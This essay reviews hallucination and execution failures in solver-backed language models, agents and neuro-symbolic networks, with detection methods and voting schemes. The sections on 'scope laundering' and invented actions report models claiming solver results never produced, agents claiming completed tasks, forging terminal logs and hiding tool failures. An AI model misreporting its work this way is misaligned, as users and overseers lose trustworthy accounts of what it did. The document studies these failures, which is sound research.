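A language model that reports a solver's result can describe a run that never took place. In hybrids where a neural network recognises symbols, such as handwritten digits, and a program reasons with them, the network can learn the wrong symbols while the program still reaches the right answer. In both cases the final answer may be correct, so checking it may not reveal the fault.

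### Reading contracts with and without a solver

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested five language models on real non-disclosure agreements. Each problem pairs a passage from a contract, P, with a claim about it, H, and has one of three answers:

- *Entailment*: P and "not H" can't both be true.
- *Contradiction*: P and H can't both be true.
- *Neutral*: both combinations are possible.

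The problems came from an existing collection, whose labels followed the way people normally interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 of the problems by the strict definitions, and 89 changed to neutral. In one of these, the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the parties might have settled the purpose elsewhere. People also find such judgements hard. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician decided the rest.

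In the simplest condition, a model read the passage and classified the claim directly. In another, Wang and colleagues had it translate both into logical formulas and prompted it to classify the claim by running the solver Z3. They also ran Z3 on the translations.

| Model | Correct from the contract text | Correct from the formulas, by the model | Correct from the formulas, by Z3 | No usable program for Z3 |
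|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

All five models scored higher when they gave the verdict themselves than when Z3 computed it, even though Z3 is a sound solver. Part of the gap arose because a missing or broken program counted as a wrong answer. Z3 was right on about 64% of the gpt-oss-120b translations it could process, close to the model's own 65.3%.

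Claude's programs all ran after up to three rounds of repair, so broken programs can't explain its gap of 8.5 percentage points. (Its solver score may be too low. Wang and colleagues also list wrong answers by type, and for Claude with Z3 these add up to 12% of problems, not the 25.5% that a score of 74.5% implies. By that list, Z3 would have done better than the model.)

### A verdict without a run

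A model can also get a better score than the solver by adding assumptions that the formulas leave out. Suppose a passenger writes only that a flight left more than two hours late. The formulas would be:

- refund if and only if delay > 180
- delay > 120

Z3 would find that both "refund" and "no refund" are compatible with these statements, so the correct verdict is neutral. A language model might instead answer that the solver has confirmed a refund. If the flight left 205 minutes late, the model is right that the passenger is owed a refund, but the refund doesn't follow from the formulas and no solver confirmed it.

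Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases where a model presents an entailment or a contradiction as the solver's result, but actually running the solver gives neutral. All five models did this, at rates from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence of faithful reasoning, in which the verdict follows from the formulas by the method the model reports. The solver Z3 treats a name such as `returns_all_copies` as an arbitrary symbol, but a language model can use the words' meaning. If the translation omits an obvious assumption, the model may supply it and reach the right verdict. Supplying assumptions also causes errors. When models classified claims directly from the contract text, their most common mistake was to treat a neutral claim as entailed.

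In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, depending on the model, the solver Z3 correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed, even though the formulas contained the necessary constraint. Wang and colleagues call this "implicit constraint blindness". It is close to an ordinary execution error, since the model had the information and mishandled it.

The scope-laundering rates may be too low or too high. They cover only disagreements with Z3, so they miss cases where a model skipped the solver but guessed the same verdict. Wang and colleagues also don't state whether the models had access to Z3 when the prompt told them to run it. If they didn't, the prompt asked for something impossible, and the rates partly reflect how models handle such a request, though the reader still gets a false account of where the verdict came from.

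### Invented actions and invented outcomes

The same problem occurs when an agent calls ordinary software instead of a solver. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, gave nine models 224 office tasks in working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They compared each service's data before and after a run, so they knew what the agent had actually changed. They also sorted the agents' errors into types, including two kinds of false report:

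- An *action hallucination* is a claim to have performed an action that does not appear in the record of the run.
- An *outcome hallucination* is a claim to have completed the task despite evidence that the agent did not.

In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a Box hub (a shared collection of files) called "Model Evaluations" and add some files to it. Box introduced the commands for hubs in July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Without documentation, the agent tried an older feature and got an empty response. It then looked up the existing collections and found only "Favorites". In its final summary, the agent nevertheless stated that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. With the documentation in its prompt, the same model used the right commands and completed the task.

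An agent can also drop a step it had planned. On a calendar task, gpt-oss-120b's plan included deleting an old calendar. The model carried out other steps but never deleted the calendar, and it reported in its final summary that everything was done.

Pysklo and colleagues found hallucinations in 36.8% of runs, ranging from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. False reports of execution account for only part of these figures, which also include other kinds of hallucination, such as inventing what a tool can do. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine AI models tested, assigned the labels. Documentation reduced the share of runs with a hallucination by 21.2 percentage points, which suggests that many of these errors began with a lack of information about the software.

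False reports seem to be less common in everyday use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In some cases, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The 2% figure excludes milder cases, and the *Agent-Diff* tasks were designed to be difficult, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

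In April 2025 the same research lab reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so. A user who knows that a model lacks tools has reason to doubt such a claim, but it is more believable in a hybrid because the model often does run the tool.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects incidents with coding assistants. In 86 of them, the assistant made an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something, and in 53 it forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log. One agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. The incidents show that these failures happen outside the laboratory, but counting them doesn't measure how often.

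Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. According to OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's examples include making up research results. But going beyond the user's intent covers much more than false reporting, so the comparison doesn't establish that false reports became more common.

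### Why these reports stay silent

A made-up tool call usually causes an error message. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls in 80,036 runs of a coding agent. Of these, 4,715 failed when the computer tried to execute them, and the agent's interface rejected the other 4,880. A false sentence in a final report causes no error message because no program executes it.

An error message from a tool doesn't guarantee that the agent will report accurately to the user either. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that met obstacles such as an unavailable download tool. The agents received the tool's error, but some withheld the failure from the user, and some claimed to have completed operations that they had not performed.

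A false report of execution, such as the agent's claim to have used a calculator it never called, is a hallucination but not an execution error. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the reference world is the record of the run. The undeleted calendar is a slightly different case because the agent had planned the deletion. The omission is probably a lapse in Reason's terms, and the false summary is a hallucination about it.

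A better interface, such as Logic-LM's fixed-rule reporter, can remove the simplest form of this failure. This works well for a single verdict but is harder to apply to an agent's free-form summary of many actions. Better models help, judging by the large differences between models in *Agent-Diff*, but even the best one hallucinated in about one run in eight. Training on correct final answers alone might not help at all, because a model can report a verdict that the solver never produced and still be right. Training would also have to reward accurate reports of what the model did.

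### Right sums from wrong digits

In some hybrids, a neural network identifies the symbols in an image, and a program then applies fixed rules to them. Developers often train these systems only on final answers, because labelling every symbol is expensive. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analysed a problem with this training called a reasoning shortcut. The system gets its training answers right, but the symbols don't mean what their names suggest.

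*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example with the digits 0 to 3. A network reads pairs of digits, a program adds them, and training provides only the correct sum. The training pairs are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, so the correct sum is always 3. The network could read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, and the program would still produce the correct sum for both pairs.

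| Digits in the images | Network's reading | Program's sum | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 (training) | 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 (training) | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 |

Both training sums are right, so training does not correct the swap. The mistake appears only when the system processes a new combination.

If the network has to give each kind of image a different digit, eight readings fit the training sums. Only 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 add up to 3. Those two pairs of digits can go with the two pairs of images in two ways, and each pair can go in either order, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Only one of the eight is correct. Telling the network which image is a 1 also settles the 2, but 0 and 3 could still be swapped, so two readings remain. (Takemura and colleagues put the number left at four. That is right only if two kinds of image may share a digit,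 in which case there were 16 readings to begin with.)

Marconato and colleagues state the general condition. Let g be the true symbols in an example, α(g) the network's reading of them, and β the program that turns symbols into an answer. A reading fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Every α that meets this condition gets the best possible training score, and all but the correct reading are shortcuts. The number of shortcuts depends on the program's rules, the examples, the training goal and the network's design. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had already noted that maximising accuracy can't distinguish correct symbols from incorrect ones when both lead to the right label.

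### How often networks take the shortcut

Marconato and colleagues tested whether three existing designs learn shortcuts in practice. They first trained each on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with every possible pair in the training data, and kept 30 runs per design that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut. The networks processed both images together, so they could read a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6, which have the same sum, without always reading 4 as 3. When the networks had to read each image separately, none of the runs learned a shortcut.

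Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data covered fewer combinations. In the next test, the training data included only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A network could confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7, for example, both equal 12. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed symbols and false ones.

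| Design | Sums | Digits | Digits with some labels and an entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 41.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.6 |

Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks got nearly every sum right while misreading nearly every digit. The last column shows the results after adding correct labels for some digits and an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often. The labels alone raised the digit score to only 21.5 for Semantic Loss and left the other two designs near zero.

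The same thing happens outside arithmetic. Marconato and colleagues trained a system to choose driving actions from photographs, using rules such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Both mean the car should stop, so the system can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still choose the right action. It scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for the 21 symbols used to choose them.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that shortcuts are harmless if the network only has to give correct answers on its original task, but become dangerous when developers reuse it. Suppose they put the network in an ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light during an emergency, the ambulance will drive on.

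### What kind of failure is a shortcut?

The final answer in a shortcut is true, so it is not a hallucination, but the explanation can be one. For example, the car makes a false claim if it stops for a pedestrian but reports that it stopped for a red light. These systems also tend to assign high confidence to wrongly learned symbols, so their confidence scores are of little use for detecting these errors.

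"Execution error" fits less well, because the program adds correctly and the network does what its training rewarded. The developers wanted correct digits but rewarded only correct sums, so the shortcut is mainly a specification error. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a misread digit is an error in the system's internal state that causes no failure until a new task depends on that digit.

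A more powerful network won't fix the problem by itself, because a shortcut already gets the best possible training score. More data helps only if it rules out wrong readings. In the example with four digits, adding the pair 1 and 3 with its sum of 4 reduces the eight readings to two, but a network could still swap 1 with 3 and 0 with 2.

Training on a second task can help for the same reason. In one of Marconato and colleagues' experiments, networks that learned only sums scored near zero on the digits themselves, while networks that learned both sums and products of the same digits scored above 98. Whether this works depends on the examples, because a network that swaps 1 and 2 still gets both their sum and their product right.

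Improving the interface between the network and the program, for example by reading each image separately, removes some shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, linked each network output to exactly one logical symbol and found significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods that pass on probabilities.

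Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, and enough labels remove the ambiguity completely. But labels cost money, and in the driving task they raised the symbol score only from 39.4 to 60.5, while the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* suggests combining labels with prototypes, which are typical examples that the network compares with new images. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes how a single labelled image per digit can resolve the ambiguity, because only the correct reading matches both the sums and how the labelled images look.

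Developers could also try renaming the symbols after training. This works if the network has only shuffled them, for example by always labelling a 4 as an 8 and an 8 as a 4, but not if it has given two digits the same label, because the program can no longer tell them apart.

### Symbols that people cannot see

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure, which they call "symbol hallucination", in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They compared networks trained through a program with general-purpose models that were only prompted. In one task, the system had to identify a plant from a photograph of a leaf. The neural part described the leaf's margin (edge), shape and texture, and a decision tree from a forestry database turned this description into the plant's name.

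The best trained system was 31 percentage points more accurate than the best prompted one. To find out why, Stein and colleagues took cases in which a system trained with the Scallop framework identified the plant correctly and a prompted Gemini model did not, and asked people to check Scallop's symbols against the photographs. The people judged 58.8% of its margin labels and 60.0% of its shape labels to be wrong, although these labels had led to the right plant. For one leaf, Gemini labeled the margin smooth and Scallop labeled it finely toothed. The photograph doesn't clearly show which is correct, but only "finely toothed" led the decision tree to the right plant.

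These percentages apply only to cases that the prompted model got wrong, so they don't measure how often Scallop's symbols are wrong overall. The people making the judgements also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.32 for margin, 0.34 for shape and 0.05 for texture. The texture judgements are therefore close to useless, and the other two are better evidence that a problem exists than of how large it is.

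The term "symbol hallucination" covers ordinary reasoning shortcuts and also cases in which the program itself is inadequate. In a task about family relationships, the prompted model extracted the correct facts from a story, but the program could not derive an answer from them. Scallop extracted a false fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, and the program reached the correct answer from it. The false fact compensated for a specification error in the program.

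Whether such a symbol is a hallucination depends on the reference world. Another leaf was folded and looked oblong in the photograph. Gemini described it as oblong, while Scallop described it as elliptical, which is correct for the species but false, or at least unsupported, as a description of the photograph. A user who reads "elliptical" as an explanation of what the system saw would be misled. The decision tree processes either label correctly, so neither case involves an execution error in the symbolic part.

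Stein and colleagues recommend using prompted models for the neural part. These models don't learn their symbols from the program's final answers, so they aren't pushed toward whatever symbols make the program succeed. They can still misread an image, and they were much less accurate on the leaf task. Larger models narrowed the gap, and the models in the study, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are well behind current ones. But even a better model can't detect fine teeth on a leaf if the photograph doesn't show them. In that case the system needs a clearer photograph, or a decision tree that accepts "unknown" as a value for the leaf's margin.

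## How can each kind of failure be detected?

Any detector can find an error only by comparing the output with something that doesn't contain the same error. For example, a network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 still gets 3 when it adds a 1 and a 2, so checking the sum won't reveal the swap, but comparing its readings with a labelled digit will. A language model's output can be compared with its other answers, its internal state or an outside source. For a procedure, the comparison can be with a second run that doesn't repeat the mistake.

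### The model's other answers

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it produced three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement with three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times (usually ten) and let the software pick tokens at random.
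2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "5 hours" and "300 minutes" share a cluster. A second language model judges this.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the clusters.

The formula for the third step is

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c.

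Suppose someone asks a model ten times how late a flight must be for a refund. Four answers give 5 hours, three give 4 hours, two give 3 hours and one gives 6 hours. Then

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Ten different answers to a question would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 (about 2.30), and ten matching answers would give 0. A developer chooses a threshold and flags any question whose entropy exceeds it.

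The true limit appears nowhere in this calculation. Ten answers of "3 hours" score 0, and so do ten answers of "5 hours", so a falsehood that the model repeats every time gets the same score as a fact it knows well. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that vary at random, and acknowledge that it does not help with misconceptions learned from training data or with systematic errors of reasoning. (They call the random errors "confabulations". A model that always answers "5 hours" confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense of the word.)

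Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and question set. When they measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average. Measuring variation in wording gave 69%, and chance would give 50%. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now very old. One question set consisted of school arithmetic problems, so besides missing facts, the method can catch an execution error if the model doesn't make the same slip every time.

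The clustering can cause false alarms. When a model answered a question about a television launch with "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### The model's internal state

Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions were short and factual, and the models had no documents to consult. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating the model's uncertainty. The table shows how many errors these seven missed on average, based on the labels from the rewording test, with and without the instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know".

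| Label | Missed, without the invitation | Missed, with the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors missed expressed uncertainty least often and gave it the highest hallucination scores. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, since admitting doubt is not hallucinating. That seems too harsh for the second column, because the invitation changed the labels but not the answers. Most of those answers were unhedged falsehoods that the detectors were right to flag.

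The 50.4% for confabulations also needs some care, because with the invitation, the only confabulations left were the few questions that the model answered wrongly even when it could decline. These are the hardest to catch, because nothing in the wording suggests doubt. Results differed greatly between the seven methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the gap between 34.2% and 35.6% is too small to be meaningful. Across all the methods, however, confabulations were harder to detect than semantic illusions under both sets of labels.

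Methods that relied on the wording of the output were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting confabulations. Among the uncertainty methods, those that used signals from inside the network detected the most confabulations. But only two methods relied on wording and four used internal signals, with one method in both groups, so this result needs repeating.

The classifiers in the H-Neurons study are also detectors of this kind. Such detectors need access to the network's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have, and they can fail on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on the final internal state of each model, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions.

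Detecting an error doesn't supply the right answer. In Kim and colleagues' test, uncertainty methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but less than 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

### An outside source

Checking an answer against the airline's current conditions exposes both the made-up 5-hour rule and the outdated 4-hour limit. It catches the made-up rule however often the model repeats it, but misses the outdated limit if the checker uses the old document behind the rule base.

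For code, the outside source can be a registry, the public list of packages that programmers can install. Dasu and colleagues sorted code hallucinations by the earliest stage at which a programmer's tools would catch them. Some would stop the code from parsing, and others would make it fail when it tried to install, import or call something that didn't exist. The remaining 43% would let the code compile and run, and were false only in comments, names or explanations, which the computer doesn't check. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that the code contains no hallucinations.

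Looking up a package name before installing it catches many invented names, and Dasu and colleagues recommend this for models of any size. However, attackers can register names that models tend to make up. The lookup then succeeds, and the programmer installs the attacker's code. Checking the publisher also helps, but the model is not a reliable source for this. MiniMax-M3, for example, attributed a nonexistent package called `@secure-io/sanitize` to Microsoft.

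### Running the procedure again

Execution errors are easier to detect because someone can work out what each step should have produced. Programmers have several ways to check the output of these steps, but each misses some errors.

The simplest sign of failure is an exception, which halts the program. The refund program would probably raise one if a passenger entered a departure time of 25:70, but the date bug raises one only if the programmer has written a check for negative delays.

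A type check compares the kind of value a program has with the kind it needs, often before the program runs. It would reject the word "late" where the rule needs a number of minutes. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses errors in a language model's reasoning and applies checks like this to logical formulas before a solver processes them. A type check can't distinguish 2 hours 25 minutes from 3 hours 25 minutes, because both are durations.

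A unit test runs part of a program on an input whose correct output is known. A test using a flight scheduled for 18:00 that leaves at 20:00 would pass despite the date bug, while one using the flight from 22:40 to 02:05 would fail. Tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. If one input in a million triggers a bug, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, combines AI with automated reasoning to look for bugs this rare in open source software.

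A program with a wrong rule will pass tests written from the same rule. Suppose a programmer reads the airline's old conditions, sets the limit at 240 minutes and writes a test that expects "no refund" after 205 minutes. The program passes this test, but it would fail if someone worked out the expected answer from the current conditions.

Language models can have the same problem when they test their own translations. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which a model generates concrete examples of a problem and a solver checks the formulas against them. This can expose careless errors in a formula, but if the model misread the refund rule, its examples could fit the misreading.

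Recomputation means doing the calculation again, preferably by a different method. A calculator would show that the model's delay of 2 hours 25 minutes is wrong. Rerunning the faulty refund program would produce the same minus 1,235 minutes, and a second Pentium from 1994 would repeat the first one's wrong quotient. Even an independent calculation will miss a wrong rule or input if both calculations use it.

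Finally, some solvers can write out their deduction for a separate proof checker, which guards against bugs in the solver. *Position* (2026) argues that a language model shouldn't replace this checker, because even good learned judges accept too many invalid proofs to meet the paper's limit of 1%. But no proof checker would catch the reversed inequality, because the resulting proof that no refund is due is valid.

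*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning. It translates each step into logic and checks it, because a model can reach a right answer through flawed steps. If a step fails the check, the error may be in the reasoning or in the translation. *SymDiag* tries to distinguish the two by having a model express each claim in two ways and flagging claims whose versions conflict.

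### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a detector, called Automated Reasoning checks, that combines several of these methods. It compares a chatbot's answers with an organisation's written policy, such as an airline's refund conditions. According to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, language models first turn the policy into formal rules, which people can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a claim, which a solver then compares with the rules.

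| Verdict | Condition | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | C follows from M and P | The delay was 205 minutes, so a refund is due |
| Invalid | "Not C" follows from M and P | The delay was 205 minutes, so no refund is due |
| Satisfiable | Neither follows | The delay was over 2 hours, so a refund is due |
| Impossible | P contradicts M | The delay was minus 1,235 minutes, and a rule excludes negative delays |
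| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | The flight was "4 hours late", which could mean on departure or on arrival |
| No translations | M has no variables for the text | The refund will arrive within a week |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process | A very long conversation |

The system detects ambiguous translations and invalid claims in separate steps. The solver first tests whether the translations are equivalent, and by default all three must agree. If they don't, the system returns up to two competing readings instead of a verdict, with cases that show how they differ, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. The system calls a claim invalid only when the translations agree and the claim contradicts the rules, and it lists the rules the claim contradicts.

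Comparing translations has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because all three models may misread a sentence in the same way. AWS states that the translation step may contain errors and that only the solver's step is mathematically sound. A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The system might call this valid if no variable records whether a note is fake, though it would probably list the phrase as untranslated.

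The "impossible" verdict can reveal an error in the specification. When An and colleagues formalised a real airline's refund policy, one rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel when their flight operated, and another granted refunds to passengers denied boarding. The system returned "impossible" for a correct answer about denied boarding and listed both rules, which showed that the first rule lacked an exception. An outdated limit that contradicted no other rule would not have triggered this verdict.

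### What "99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The figure above 99% in the research paper is for something else, which An and colleagues call soundness (though it is not the logical property of that name):

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

They tested 563 answers about policy documents three times each, making 1,689 decisions, of which 1,131 were on valid answers and 558 on answers that were not valid. The system approved 10 of the 558, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

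A detector that rejected every answer would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, but argue that a false approval costs a bank or an airline much more than an unnecessary referral to staff. Their argument is reasonable, but describing the measure as "99% accuracy" is misleading, because 10 of the 179 answers the system approved were wrong, or about 1 in 18.

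| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| The same with one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |

SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers sampled from a model. It was right far more often than Automated Reasoning checks, but it accepted nearly 12 times as many wrong answers.

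Nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules before this test. The researchers created most of the wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by removing a condition, so real chatbots' mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. In a separate test on the airline's policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. That test had only 62 cases, and the people correcting the rules had already run some of them.

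### Which detector catches which refund error?

In the table, we assume that the detector covers this flight and that Automated Reasoning checks have the correct 3-hour rule and translate the exchange correctly.

| Detector | 1. Made-up 5-hour rule | 2. Model's wrong delay | 3. Outdated 4-hour rule | 4. Ignored change of date | 5. Reversed inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | If the rule varies | If the delay varies | No | No | If the translation varies |
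| Internal signals | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| Comparing the rule with current conditions | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exception or type check | No | No | No | If it rejects negative delays | No |
| Recalculating the delay | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Test with an answer worked out from current conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking the solver's proof | No | No | No | No | No |
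| Automated Reasoning checks | Yes | If the solver does the subtraction | Yes | If the solver does the subtraction | Yes |

Comparing the rule with the current conditions and recalculating the delay would together catch all five errors, but neither check would catch them all alone. The hand-worked test also catches all five, but only for this flight. A language model that passes it may still answer incorrectly when the next passenger words the question differently.

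Automated Reasoning checks can miss a wrong delay because a chatbot's answer may supply premises as well as claims. If the chatbot answers "Your flight was 2 hours 25 minutes late, so no refund is due", the translation may contain the premise "delay = 145" and the claim "no refund". The claim follows from that premise and the 3-hour rule, so the verdict is "valid". To catch the error, the policy needs variables for the scheduled and actual departure times and a rule that calculates the delay from them.

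## What should a system do once it has failed?

Even if a detector shows that the refund answer is wrong, the passenger still needs a correct one. How the system should respond depends largely on whether the error would recur if it tried again. A subtraction slip probably wouldn't recur, but a wrong 4-hour limit stored in a rule base certainly would.

A system can try again, take a vote among several attempts, repair the faulty part, go back to an earlier state, look up a missing fact, decline to answer, or hand the case to a person. For the five refund errors, the choice looks like this:

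| Wrong answer | What should help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Made-up 5-hour rule | Looking up the current conditions, or declining to answer if the search finds nothing | Voting, if the model makes up the same rule each time |
| 2. Model's wrong delay | Voting, or passing the subtraction to a calculator | Looking up the conditions, which the model already has |
| 3. Outdated 4-hour rule | A person correcting the rule and reopening the cases it decided | Voting among copies of the rule base |
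| 4. Ignored change of date | Repairing the subtraction | Restarting the program |
| 5. Reversed inequality | Translating the conditions again and comparing the results | Running the solver again on the same formula |

Retrying takes the least work, and it suits temporary failures, such as a dropped connection to an airline's database. A conventional program that receives the same input will normally repeat its mistake. A language model may not, because the software samples tokens at random. But if its two answers differ, the system needs at least a third answer or an outside check to tell which is right.

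### Slips and shared beliefs

Suppose three voters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three voters are right or if exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.970299 + 0.029403 = 0.999702

The majority is therefore wrong about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 100 times for a single voter.

Suppose all three voters wrongly apply a rule that the airline gives refunds only for delays of more than 5 hours. Each answers "no refund" for a delay of 3 hours 25 minutes, so the majority is wrong every time. Adding a hundred more voters with the same error would change nothing. Each voter could still be 99% accurate overall, if questions that depend on this rule make up 1% of the total and the voter gets everything else right. The majority would then also be 99% accurate, no better than a single voter.

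Real voters usually fall between these extremes. If half of each voter's errors came from shared beliefs and half from independent slips, the majority would be wrong on about 0.51% of questions. Voting would remove nearly all the slips and none of the shared errors. (Semantic entropy misses a repeated falsehood for the same reason.)

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. That takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, whereas the reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* broke down at about 8 disks. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The system worked as follows:

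1. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. No call included the full history, so a string of old mistakes could not encourage new ones.
2. The software discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked for another.
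3. For each move, the software collected replies until one answer led every other by three votes.

Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p, and only one wrong move competes with it. The chance that the right move is the first to lead by k votes is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

All s moves are right with probability P^s. For 1,048,575 moves, this gives:

| Accuracy of each reply | No voting (k = 1) | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
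|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | Almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

At 99.9% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote lets the system complete a task about a thousand times longer. The required lead therefore grows very slowly with task length, which is why a cheap model could finish this task without a wrong move.

The calculation assumes independent errors, and Meyerson and colleagues tested this before the full run. They ran the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, and it got no position wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds.

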